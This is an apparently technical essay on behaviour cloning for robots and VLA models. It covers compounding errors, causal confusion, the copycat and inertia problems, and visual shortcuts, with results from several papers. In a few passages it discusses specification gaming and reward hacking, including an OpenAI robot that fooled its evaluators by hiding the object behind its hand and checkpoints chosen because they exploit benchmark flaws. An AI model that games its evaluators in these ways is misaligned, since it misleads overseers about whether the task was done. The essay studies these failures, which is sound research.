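For the 300-step attempt, the extra cost could be as much as 90. Assuming that errors are spread evenly, and counting only the steps from each mistake onward, lowers this bound to about 45, because a mistake at step 200 can spoil only the last 101 steps. Either way, doubling the length of the attempt quadruples the bound. Ross and colleagues note that the cost actually grows quadratically on some problems.

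The bound is lower if mistakes are recoverable. If the demonstrator, taking over after any wrong action, could always limit the damage to 5 steps' worth of cost, the bound would fall to $5T\varepsilon$, or 1.5 in the example. But $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, which is why DAgger collects its corrections in those states. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that algorithms that can query the expert, like DAgger, do no better than plain cloning in the worst case.

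Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give defenders of cloning a better reply. They analyse the logarithmic loss given earlier for behaviour cloning, and bound the difference between whole trajectories directly instead of scaling up a per-step error. If the total reward has a fixed range whatever the task's length $T$, as when a robot is scored only on whether a drawer opens, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy need not grow with $T$. In tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between the clone's performance and its expert's stayed level or shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

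This makes the quadratic bound seem too pessimistic for many tasks. But the theory assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy, which may not hold when a person steering a robot sees things that its cameras don't capture. Foster and colleagues also find that quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices are partly random and each step has its own reward. Human operators certainly vary, but the experts in the walker and BeamRider tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

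### The cloning loss as a proxy

Cloning does optimise an objective, the imitation loss, but that objective isn't the task. Ross and colleagues call the loss a surrogate for the true cost, which the learner may never observe. A policy can have a low loss and still behave badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports driving policies that drove worse despite predicting better.

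Christiano objects that the closest imitation a robot can manage may perform terribly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If it always stacks them, it never matches the person's behaviour, whereas if it always knocks them over, it matches 5% of the time. A robot that fails every time is the best imitation by several natural measures, including the KL divergence and the difficulty of telling the robot and the person apart.

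The total variation bound doesn't rule this out. The distance between the person and the robot that always fails is 0.95, so the bound on the robot's failure rate is the person's 5% plus 95%, or 100%. The bound is informative only when the robot copies the person closely, which cloning doesn't guarantee.

Teleoperation removes much of this problem, because the operator performs the demonstration with the robot's own arm. The robot can therefore make every recorded movement at the recorded speed. Christiano proposes having the user operate the system by remote control, but he doesn't think this resolves the basic difficulty. The person and the robot still differ in what they can perceive, and the network still has the same limits.

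Defenders can also accept that the loss is a proxy but deny that this amounts to gaming, because nothing the policy does can change the recordings. This argument would not cover an imitation system that was rewarded, as it acted, for matching a person's choices, because its actions could affect the comparison. Even where the argument holds, the policy may still fail to stack the blocks.

### Searches outside the training loss

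Developers may try out behaviours even if the cloning algorithm does not. A team typically saves many versions of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose it saves 20, tests each on a benchmark and releases the one with the highest success rate. If each checkpoint has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the benchmark, the chance that the released one does is at most 20%. It reaches 20% only if no more than one checkpoint in any set of 20 exploits a flaw, and that checkpoint always has the highest success rate.

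A team could plausibly select a flawed checkpoint if the flaw raises its benchmark score. In a benchmark where each scene always comes with the same task, a checkpoint that follows instructions might score 95% and one that ignores them 97%. The team would release the one that ignores instructions. This counts as gaming in the narrow sense because the team used the benchmark score to choose the policy, even though no training step used it.

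Some well-known imitation-learning methods include a form of selection. DAgger trains a series of policies and returns the one that does best on validation. In one of their remedies for causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues run cloned policies that attend to different parts of the input, then use the task reward to choose among them. Developers also select data, and Wan and colleagues list tools such as Re-Mix, DataMIL and Demo-SCORE, which estimate how useful a demonstration is for training.

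Choosing among 20 checkpoints is a weak search compared with thousands of reinforcement learning updates, because it can only pick from what cloning has already produced, whereas each update can push a policy further towards the flaw. Selection is also sometimes unnecessary, since Ross and colleagues note that DAgger keeps its guarantee if the developer picks one of its policies at random. The more worrying case is a team that spends months changing its data and settings and keeps whatever raises the benchmark score. That is a slow search, but the resulting policy would still be labelled "trained by imitation".

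A more speculative objection is that the policy itself may learn to search. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a forum post, argues that because people plan, a flexible model trained to imitate their decisions should end up approximating that planning. The model would then contain an optimiser that nobody built on purpose. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* replies that an imitator's agency comes from the agent it copies and that careful training can avoid an optimiser with aims of its own.

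Cohen and Hutter answer a related worry, that a goal-directed part of the imitator might take control of the outside world to predict people better. They argue that such a part would have no reason to believe it could affect anything beyond the computation it runs in, because it had never done so. This dispute seems remote for a robot arm. If a cloned policy learned to plan, it would most naturally plan towards what its operators were trying to do, and that would include meeting an evaluator's success rule only if the operators were trying to meet it.

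### Demonstrators who cut corners

Operators may well do only what a rule requires, especially if somebody checks their recordings. A company might pay for each accepted demonstration of "open the middle drawer" and accept any recording in which the drawer moves 54 mm. The quickest way to earn money is then to tug the handle sharply and let go, which leaves the drawer not open enough to be useful. If 40% of recordings show this and the clone's rate is within 5 percentage points of its demonstrators', the clone will do the same in 35 to 45% of attempts. In this example the operators found a way to game the acceptance rule, which acted as their reward, and cloning only copied it.

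It is hard to say how often this happens because there is little direct evidence on how pay or quotas affect teleoperators. There is more evidence on demonstration quality in general. Gammelli and colleagues warn that imitation may work poorly when the expert is inconsistent or suboptimal, and several of the tools in Wan and colleagues' survey were developed because some demonstrations are more useful than others. One of them, RINSE, scores the smoothness of a recorded movement. But clumsiness is different from gaming, and a tool designed to detect it could easily miss a smooth but useless tug.

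Gammelli and colleagues allow the demonstrator to be an existing control policy instead of a person, and that policy may have learned from a faulty reward. A policy cloned from Popov and colleagues' brick-flipping arm would also flip bricks, even though it had never received a reward.

All of this is consistent with the claim that a clone games no more than its demonstrators, but a clone can still game a great deal if they do. In practice, the best defence of cloning on this point may be that its data are fixed. A reviewer can watch the recordings before training and throw out the bad ones, while a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing behaviour that nobody has reviewed.

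### States that nobody demonstrated

The value of $\delta$ applies to one mix of scenes and instructions. Demonstrations in another kitchen might have looked quite different, so a policy that stays close to the demonstrations in the old kitchen could be any distance from them in the new one. Even in the old kitchen, the derivation of $T\varepsilon$ follows the policy only until it first departs from the demonstrated behaviour, and assumes the worst afterwards.

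*Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success when the robot acts. It recommends tracing failures to causes such as data coverage, training choices and changes between training and use, rather than blaming supervised learning itself. It also distinguishes demonstrations across varied environments and objects from repeated demonstrations in the same conditions. For example, a thousand more recordings of one drawer may reduce $\varepsilon$ for that drawer but do little for other drawers.

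Reward-trained policies have no general guarantee in a new kitchen either, so the lack of one for cloned policies is hardly a reason to prefer reward training. Defenders of cloning can add that most accidents in unfamiliar states, like the gripper drifting away from the handle, score badly and so don't resemble gaming. An unguided policy would need luck to satisfy a success rule without doing the task, and no process would then make the lucky behaviour more common.

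This reply works for drifting grippers but not for shortcuts. A policy that relies on a correlation in its demonstrations can score well as long as the correlation holds, without luck or any search for a high score.

### The claim that survives

Pure cloning involves no search against an outcome score if the policy learns from fixed demonstrations, nobody used such a score to choose the data or the checkpoint, and the operators weren't trying to raise one themselves. That search is one way errors in a score turn into frequent behaviour, so its absence is a real difference from reinforcement learning.

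Imitation can still produce failures that look like gaming to an observer. CeSIA describes how language models that imitate people who know more than they do can pick up the confidence without the knowledge and make up facts. A robot could fail in a similar way. Suppose an operator always checks by eye that the gripper has hold of a cup before lifting it, but the robot's camera can't see the grip. A robot trained to imitate the operator may lift at the usual moment whether or not it is holding the cup. Someone watching through that camera would see what looks like a successful grasp, as OpenAI's evaluators did when their robot put its hand between the camera and the object. OpenAI's robot learned the trick because people approved of it, while the imitating robot would have learned only when operators lift.

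## Causal confusion and copied actions in behaviour cloning

A robot that lifts at the usual moment, whether or not it is holding the cup, makes the same kind of mistake as a driving policy that brakes only when a dashboard light is on. De Haan and colleagues compare that driving policy with one that has the same architecture and is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only the policy with the masked dashboard drives well. Worse performance with more information is a symptom of this mistake.

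### Why the recordings hide the mistake

De Haan and colleagues explain this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. At time $t$ the policy sees inputs $X^t_1, \ldots, X^t_n$, and the expert takes action $A^t$. Some inputs influence the action and the rest are nuisance variables, but all of them depend on the previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes. A moment later the pedestrian is still in view, the brake light is on, and the driver is still braking. The light and the continued braking both depend on the previous state and action, so $Z^t$ is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so creates a correlation between them.

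Developers usually check a cloned policy on recorded demonstrations that they held out of training. The correlation between the light and the pedal holds there too, because the same drivers were pressing the pedal. It fails only when the policy's own actions control the light.

Cloning estimates $p(A^t \mid X^t)$, the probability of the expert's action given what was in view. A policy that acts on its own needs $p(A^t \mid \mathrm{do}(X^t))$, where "do" means someone sets the inputs by hand. For example, switching on the brake indicator bulb by hand wouldn't make a driver brake. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can match the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has the right causal graph.

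Statistical analysis of the recordings may not find that graph either. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, after adding the previous action to the input. The two inputs that guided the expert shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its action, and the previous action, which did not guide it, shared 0.65. After they accounted for the past state and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's present state follows almost entirely from its past. A standard algorithm for discovering causes would therefore conclude that none of the three inputs mattered.

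### Planting the previous action

The main experiments used the same trick on five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the policy also saw the expert's previous action, as an extra number for MountainCar and Hopper or as a small symbol on the screen for the games. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

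All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, policies in the original version approached the expert's reward, but those in the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. On Pong, the confounded policy had a lower held-out loss than the original policy but played worse.

Because the experimenters planted the misleading input, these results show that a cloned policy can rely on such an input, but not how often this happens in practice. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce a table from Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received only the current view, while the other also received the car's past positions.

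| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data, but it drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. That seems a little too strong, because the spreads for collisions overlap heavily and Wang and colleagues hadn't tested why history hurt. But causal confusion would produce better held-out prediction alongside worse driving, and ordinary overfitting wouldn't.

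### Searching for the right inputs

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train one network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, and then to find out which subset it should ignore. For the Atari games, they first compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network that tries to give each number a separate meaning. A mask $G$ holds a 1 for each number that the policy may use and a 0 for each that it must ignore. The policy is

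$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),$$

where $X \odot G$ sets the ignored inputs to zero. Training draws a new mask at random for each example, so the one network learns to act under all of them. Thirty inputs allow about a billion masks, and each mask amounts to a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to.

One algorithm for choosing among the masks runs the mixture of policies and asks the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. It then raises the probability of masks whose policies agree with the expert's answers. On MountainCar and Hopper, it found the true causes with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. It didn't work on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the reward.

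The other way is to let the policies act. The algorithm draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a weight to each input by linear regression, so that inputs whose use correlated with high rewards are more likely to be included in later masks. After tens of episodes, this method also found the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown it performed as well as a policy trained without the planted symbol, and on Enduro it performed much better than the confounded policy.

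These trials reintroduce a reward. If that reward is faulty, the search could select a bad mask, although it can only switch inputs on or off. Choosing checkpoints by their benchmark scores carries a similar risk.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use neither the reward nor expert queries. They vary the starting state of each demonstration, and mask an input if no feature of the starting state is statistically linked both to that input and to the expert's next few actions. Under their assumptions, the method never masks a real cause. They assume, among other things, that a developer can set the starting state, which is easy in their two test systems, CartPole and Reacher, but harder on a public road.

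De Haan and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which lets the policy act during training and rewards it when its trajectories look like the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the planted action, though it needed about 1,500 episodes. On the Atari games it never did better than chance. Letting a policy act during training can expose a shortcut that fails. Plain cloning trains only on fixed recordings, which prevent the policy from exploiting a score but also keep this kind of mistake hidden during training.

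### The copycat problem

A policy can infer the previous action even when it isn't shown on the screen. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) consider a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. Two successive images are enough to tell whether the car was moving, and so what the driver had been doing. If the recording has 100 steps of braking followed by 100 of driving, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 199 of the 200 steps right. When the same policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous action, so once stopped at the light it never drives off.

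"Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories" (Wen et al., 2020) named the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees past observations recovers the previous action from them and repeats it. Wen et al. expect this when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the history.

To test for copying, they measured how predictable a policy's actions are. They cloned policies for six simulated robots, showing them only joint positions, so that the policies needed two successive observations to work out speeds. For each expert and each clone, they then trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. A policy that copies its own previous actions should be easier to predict than an expert that reacts to events. The clone was easier to predict on all six robots. On Hopper, the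 prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Across the robots, clones whose error was further below the expert's tended to earn lower rewards. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving.

However, predictability is only indirect evidence that a clone copies past actions. Cloning with a squared-error loss averages out randomness in the expert's actions, which would make a clone smoother and easier to predict even without such copying. It is harder to explain the runners that never left the starting position by this averaging.

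Wen and colleagues' remedy trains two networks against each other. One turns the observations into features for choosing the next action, while the other, an adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from those features. The first network is penalised when the adversary succeeds. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the first network is not penalised for keeping information that the two actions share. A further term penalises the total amount of information in the features. This method raised the reward on Walker2D, a two-legged walker, from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert.

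The Hopper results show most clearly that a policy with a lower imitation loss can earn less reward. The policy trained with the adversary but without the information penalty had about ten times the ordinary clone's error in predicting the expert's next action (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). A developer who chose between the two by held-out loss would have picked the ordinary clone, despite its lower reward.

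### Cars that stop and never restart

Driving researchers call the same behaviour the inertia problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) use the term for episodes in which the controller stops the car and never gets it moving again. When they trained networks from scratch on increasing amounts of data in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, inertia caused a larger share of the failures, so collecting more of the same recordings didn't cure it.

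A driving policy can learn to repeat past actions even without seeing past images. The recordings that Codevilla and colleagues released include the car's speed, and a driver who is stopped stays stopped at almost every step, so a policy can learn to keep waiting whenever the speed is zero. They partly countered the problem by also training the network to predict the speed.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give an inequality for when cloning will prefer to copy. Let $\epsilon_{\text{CP}}$ be the fraction of steps at which the expert's action changes unpredictably, and suppose that copying costs an error of 1 at each of these and nothing elsewhere. Let $\theta^{R*}$ be the network weights that would earn the most reward on the road. Training favours the copycat if

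$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathcal D}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{\text{CP}},$$

that is, if the best driver's mean squared error on the recordings is larger than the copycat's. In the traffic-light recording, copying has an average error of 1/200, or 0.005. A policy that watches the light but is slightly off in how hard it presses the pedals might average 0.01, and it would lose. If the loss counts the moment of change five times, the copycat's average rises to about 0.025, and the attentive policy wins.

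In the keyframe remedy, the developer trains a small network to predict each expert action from earlier actions only, then gives the steps where it fails more weight in the cloning loss. The weights can't be too large, because Wen and colleagues saw some policies trained with very large weights fail even to stay in lane.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) change the network instead. One part, the memory, sees the history and learns to predict only the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. While the driver keeps doing the same thing, this change is zero, so storing the previous action does little to improve the prediction. The main policy sees the current image and the features the memory part has learned. Its training can't alter the memory part, which keeps the shortcut from returning.

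Both groups tested their methods in CARLA's dense traffic, using conditions that matched the training data. The table gives successful episodes out of 100.

| Method | Wen and colleagues, speed shown | Wen and colleagues, speed hidden | Chuang and colleagues, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Cloning, with history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
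| Residual prediction | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |
| DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

Adding earlier images lowered the success rate only when the policy was also given its speed. When the speed was hidden, the policy needed earlier images to estimate it, and a policy with history did far better than one without, even if it partly copied its previous actions. The keyframe method did better than ordinary cloning from history in both settings, but when the speed was given it only matched the policy that used a single image.

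Much of the gain from residual prediction may come from giving the current image its own pathway, rather than from predicting the change in action. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory part to predict the previous action itself, which is the information they wanted to remove, the policy still succeeded 47.0 times. This was 13 points better than ordinary cloning with history, compared with 18 points for their own method.

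They also tested for copying directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy's action was to keep driving, then replaced every past image with the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The ordinary cloned policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of these cases, compared with 23.0% for the keyframe policy and 16.2% for residual prediction. This is better evidence of copying than predictability is, because only the history changed. However, recordings rarely show a car standing still on a clear road, so some of the errors may be due to the unfamiliar input.

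### Recording where the demonstrator looks

Newer remedies ask the demonstrator for more than actions. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record people's eye movements while they play Atari games or drive in CARLA. Their method draws a soft spot around each point of gaze, adds fainter spots for moments just before and after, and obtains a mask $g_i$ for every image. Training then minimises

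$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda L_{\text{GP}},$$

where $L_{\text{GP}}$ is the squared difference between $g_i$ and a map of where the network's image features are most active. This pushes the network towards what the person was looking at. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker once training is over.

They tested 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. On average, the gaze method scored 27% higher than ordinary cloning in these games and 13% higher in the normal versions. In some games it recovered only part of the score lost to the printed action. On DemonAttack, ordinary cloning scored 734 in the normal game and 263 with the printed action, and the gaze method raised the score with the printed action to 437. In CARLA the driving score improved by about 8%, but they trained only one model per method, on ten tasks they had picked as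 likely to cause confusion.

A player has no reason to look at a printed digit, so training with gaze data can make a network ignore it. It is less clear how gaze could help when the player must watch the things whose movement reveals the previous action, such as the car ahead. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they didn't design the method for the copycat problem.

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, apply a similar idea to a real robot arm. People put markers on the objects that matter and describe the task aloud, so that a robot learning to fetch a coffee cup doesn't learn to reach beside the bowl that always stood next to it. Dai and colleagues report higher success rates than methods that leave the robot to work out which objects matter, especially in new situations.

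### Robot policies with longer memories

Many current robot policies avoid copying their past actions by having no memory. According to *BPP* (2026), which gives policies a few key past frames instead of the full history, most high-performing policies choose actions from the current observation alone. Some designs add memory but keep it separate from the choice of action. TraceVLA draws the robot's past path onto its image, and MemER retrieves relevant past experiences but leaves the action to a policy without memory. *BPP* also warns that a long history contains many other irrelevant patterns that a policy can pick up.

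A VLA without memory could still copy its previous gripper command, because its input usually includes the position of its own gripper. If the operator closes the gripper at one of the 200 steps in a drawer demonstration, a policy that always leaves the gripper as it is would get 199 gripper commands right but never grasp the handle.

Predicting actions in chunks makes this shortcut produce more errors. Suppose the policy predicts 16 commands from each of the 200 steps, or 3,200 in all. If it copies, a chunk that starts when the gripper closes is wrong in all 16 commands, one that starts a step earlier is wrong in 15, and so on, for a total of 136 errors. Copying now gets 4.3% of commands wrong instead of 0.5%. A policy that uses images of the gripper approaching the handle can predict the change and avoid most of these errors. Chunking doesn't help at a traffic light that changes without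 warning. Even a policy that responds to the light would make 120 of the 136 errors, so its advantage over copying would still be only 0.5% of commands.

Recent experiments with memory have had mixed results. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that robot policies often perform substantially worse when given a longer history. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that more data greatly reduces this problem, and that the amount needed depends on the manipulation skill and the network's architecture. This finding is more encouraging than what Codevilla and colleagues saw in driving, but the tasks and networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

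In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), several methods for training policies with long histories worked without special measures on most tasks. The exception was pushing a T-shaped block, where policies with longer histories did better when they executed fewer actions before looking again. For one simulated version, the paper tentatively attributes this to causal confusion, made worse by plain graphics in which different positions of the block looked alike.

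None of this settles whether VLAs with memory copy their own past actions. Chuang and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt by keeping the current image and instruction, replacing the history, and checking whether the arm's actions change when they shouldn't. No one seems to have published results from such a test on a VLA with memory.

### Does a copycat policy game the imitation loss?

Wen and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that the imitator "learns to cheat", which is arguably literally true. The copycat policy does very well at the stated objective, predicting the expert's actions, without acquiring the skill that the demonstrations were supposed to teach. This fits the broad definition of specification gaming. On Pong and Hopper, the policies with lower loss also earned less reward, much as a proxy and a true reward diverge under heavy optimisation.

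But copying isn't always the best way to lower the loss. In the CARLA experiments with the speed hidden, the keyframe policy had a lower ordinary loss than the policy trained directly on that loss, even on the training data. Wen and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that ordinary training had got stuck on an easy shortcut. If so, the copycat was a poor solution that training found early, rather than a particularly effective way to exploit the objective.

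The stronger objection is that training never rewarded the copycat policy for how it drove. A car gains nothing by staying put at a green light, and no search made staying put more common because it scored well. The copying is also poor imitation. Wen and colleagues let the policies drive and compared each action with what the scripted expert would have done in the same situation. With the speed hidden, the error was 0.40 for ordinary cloning with history and 0.16 for the keyframe policy. An imitation loss that covered the situations the policy got itself into would have penalised the copying.

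This objection seems right for gaming in the narrow sense, which requires a score of the robot's own conduct. The difference also matters in practice, because a reward-hacking policy scores well on the measure its developers are watching, whereas a copycat policy that never moves fails almost any test in which it drives.

A badly chosen test could still hide the inertia problem. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) counts a trial as an inertia failure if the car has been almost stationary for at least 15 seconds when time runs out. It reports that policies that press the accelerator more get stuck less often but hit other cars more often, so it adds the two failure rates together. A team that counted only collisions would rank a car that never moved highest. If the team used that count to choose among cloned policies, it would be selecting for the inertia problem, and the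 copycat policy would then also be gaming a score in the narrow sense.

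## Visual shortcuts in vision-language-action models

Even without past frames, a VLA can take shortcuts, because a single image shows the camera's position, the background and the type of robot arm as well as the task. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets that includes Bridge and RT-1. They used SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic versions of scenes from those two datasets. When told to "put the spoon on the towel", all three policies consistently went for a coke can instead. The spoon task comes from Bridge, while the coke-can task appears only in RT-1.

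Xing and colleagues point out that vision-language models typically train on fewer images than Open X-Embodiment has episodes, yet still generalise well. They therefore doubt that a shortage of data explains the mistake, and blame how the collection is put together.

### A patchwork of narrow datasets

Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment. Most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and the images within each dataset vary far less than those in ordinary image collections. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one dataset. Each laboratory's camera angles and backgrounds therefore appear with its own short list of tasks.

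Their theory uses the split described earlier between relevant factors $u$ (such as the instruction) and irrelevant factors $v$ (such as the viewpoint). The entropy $H$ of a factor is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value: 0 if there is only one value, 2 if there are four equally likely ones. Suppose two equally large datasets have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, and that $u$ and $v$ vary independently within each. In the pooled data, the viewpoint shows which dataset an image came from, and this is exactly one bit of information about $u$. The same bit adds to the average entropy within the datasets, so $H(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}[H(u_1)+H(u_2)] + 1$, and likewise for $v$. The normalised mutual information, which is the shared information divided by the average entropy of the two factors, is then

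$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

If each laboratory has one instruction and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, so each factor completely determines the other. With four equally likely values per factor in each laboratory, $C$ is 8 and the result falls to about 0.33.

This measure can overstate the benefit of diversity. If each laboratory records a single instruction from four viewpoints, $C$ is 4 and the result is 0.5, yet the viewpoint still completely determines the instruction. Adding instructions helps more, because a policy then can't identify the task from the viewpoint alone.

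Xing and colleagues also argue that datasets with shared values produce weaker shortcuts. Their bound for this case is zero whenever two datasets share every value, which is right only if those values are equally common in both. For example, one laboratory might film 90% of its episodes from the left and, independently, devote 90% of them to the middle drawer, while another does the same with the right-hand camera and the upper drawer. The two datasets share both viewpoints and both tasks, but the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task is still 0.32.

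*APT* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of the training loss. If the image $o$ leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$, then

$$0 \le H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o,\ell) \le H(\ell \mid o) \le \epsilon,$$

so the best policy that ignores instructions has a loss at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best policy that reads them. If 99% of the demonstrations in a scene carry the same instruction, $\epsilon$ is about 0.08 bits. *LangForce* (2026) also traces the shortcut to data in which the scene nearly determines the goal.

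Xing and colleagues use a linear model to suggest why a network would prefer the image when image and instruction are equally informative. The model is trained on two datasets, and all its weights start at zero. The first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its input and the action, which grows with the distance between the two datasets' values of that input. In Open X-Embodiment, images from different laboratories are far apart, while instructions are similar because they all concern picking, placing, opening and closing. Early training would therefore favour the image, though a large pretrained network may not behave like a linear model.

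### Changing the viewpoints in simulation

Xing and colleagues ran the simulated tests described earlier, with mismatched viewpoints and object positions, on LIBERO tasks where an arm moves a bowl onto a plate. They removed a second bowl from the scene, leaving only one. A policy could have succeeded by reaching for that bowl and ignoring both the instruction and the viewpoint. A policy that relied on the viewpoint instead reached for a place where the bowl used to be.

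They trained Diffusion Policy (which takes images but no instructions) and MiniVLA (a small VLA) from scratch, and fine-tuned the pretrained $\pi_0$. People scored each test video 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for none. At first, all three models relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded on mismatched combinations. As the range of viewpoints in each set widened, or the two ranges moved closer together, the models relied on the shortcut less and some attempts succeeded. More bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy.

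These results show the direction of the effect but not how much diversity a real dataset needs, because Xing and colleagues chose the viewpoints to capture the transition. They also widened each range around a fixed centre, which narrows the gap between the ranges, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from diversity and how much from the smaller gap.

Adding diversity sometimes made performance worse. MiniVLA's success on mismatched combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero when the number of viewpoints was increased from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own. Real datasets can have a similar problem. In one Berkeley dataset, people's activity in the background changed at about the same time as the task, so the background became a clue to the task.

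### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues tried two remedies for the $\pi_0$ policy that chose between two tasks by camera viewpoint, and tested them on a real arm with the cameras swapped. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The other used an image-generation network, ZeroNVS, to recreate each existing image from the opposite camera's viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
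|---|---|---|
| Each task from one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The tests had only about ten trials per condition, but an increase from 20% to 75% is large. If each camera has as many new recordings as old ones, adding the third object lowers the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and instruction from 1 to 0.4. This doesn't logically rule out the shortcut, because a policy could check whether the instruction names the third object, otherwise choose by viewpoint, and still fit every demonstration. The policy didn't do this, presumably because once it had to use the instruction for one object, using it for all three was simpler.

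Another remedy is to cut objects out of the images and paste them into each other's scenes. In a real-robot test where viewpoint and background were both correlated with the object, this lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. Xing and colleagues focused on shortcut behaviour in these tests and did not report task success.

These remedies require the developer to know which feature to vary. Xing and colleagues say their analysis doesn't identify which correlations policies exploit in collections like Open X-Embodiment. The policies that went for the Coke can may have relied on the background, the viewpoint or the robot's appearance.

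### Different backbones on the same demonstrations

The data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same demonstrations differ greatly. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) paired each of two LIBERO bowl tasks with its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. When the viewpoints differed most, $\pi_0$ went for the wrong bowl position in 99% of trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, though it succeeded in only 10% of trials.

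Much of this difference came from the backbone, the underlying vision-language model. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's backbone with its predecessor, the shortcut rate rose to 45%. Qwen2.5-VL, the backbone with the best general benchmark scores, also gave a high shortcut rate. Earlier training on robot actions also reduced shortcut use. In a second simulator, where the background colour correlated with the task, SmolVLA never used the shortcut, but the same network without that training always did.

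To see where the shortcut arises, they compared the network's internal state $h$ just before it produces an action with two reference states: $c_{\text{task}}$, the average state for the instructed task, and $c_{\text{cue}}$, the average for the task that used to go with the viewpoint. The action margin is

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert},$$

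which is positive when the state is closer to the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, a higher margin went with a higher shortcut rate (a rank correlation of 0.83). Gerigk and colleagues then blocked the action module's access to the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In early layers, the image pushed the state towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers, while in models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or even went the wrong way.

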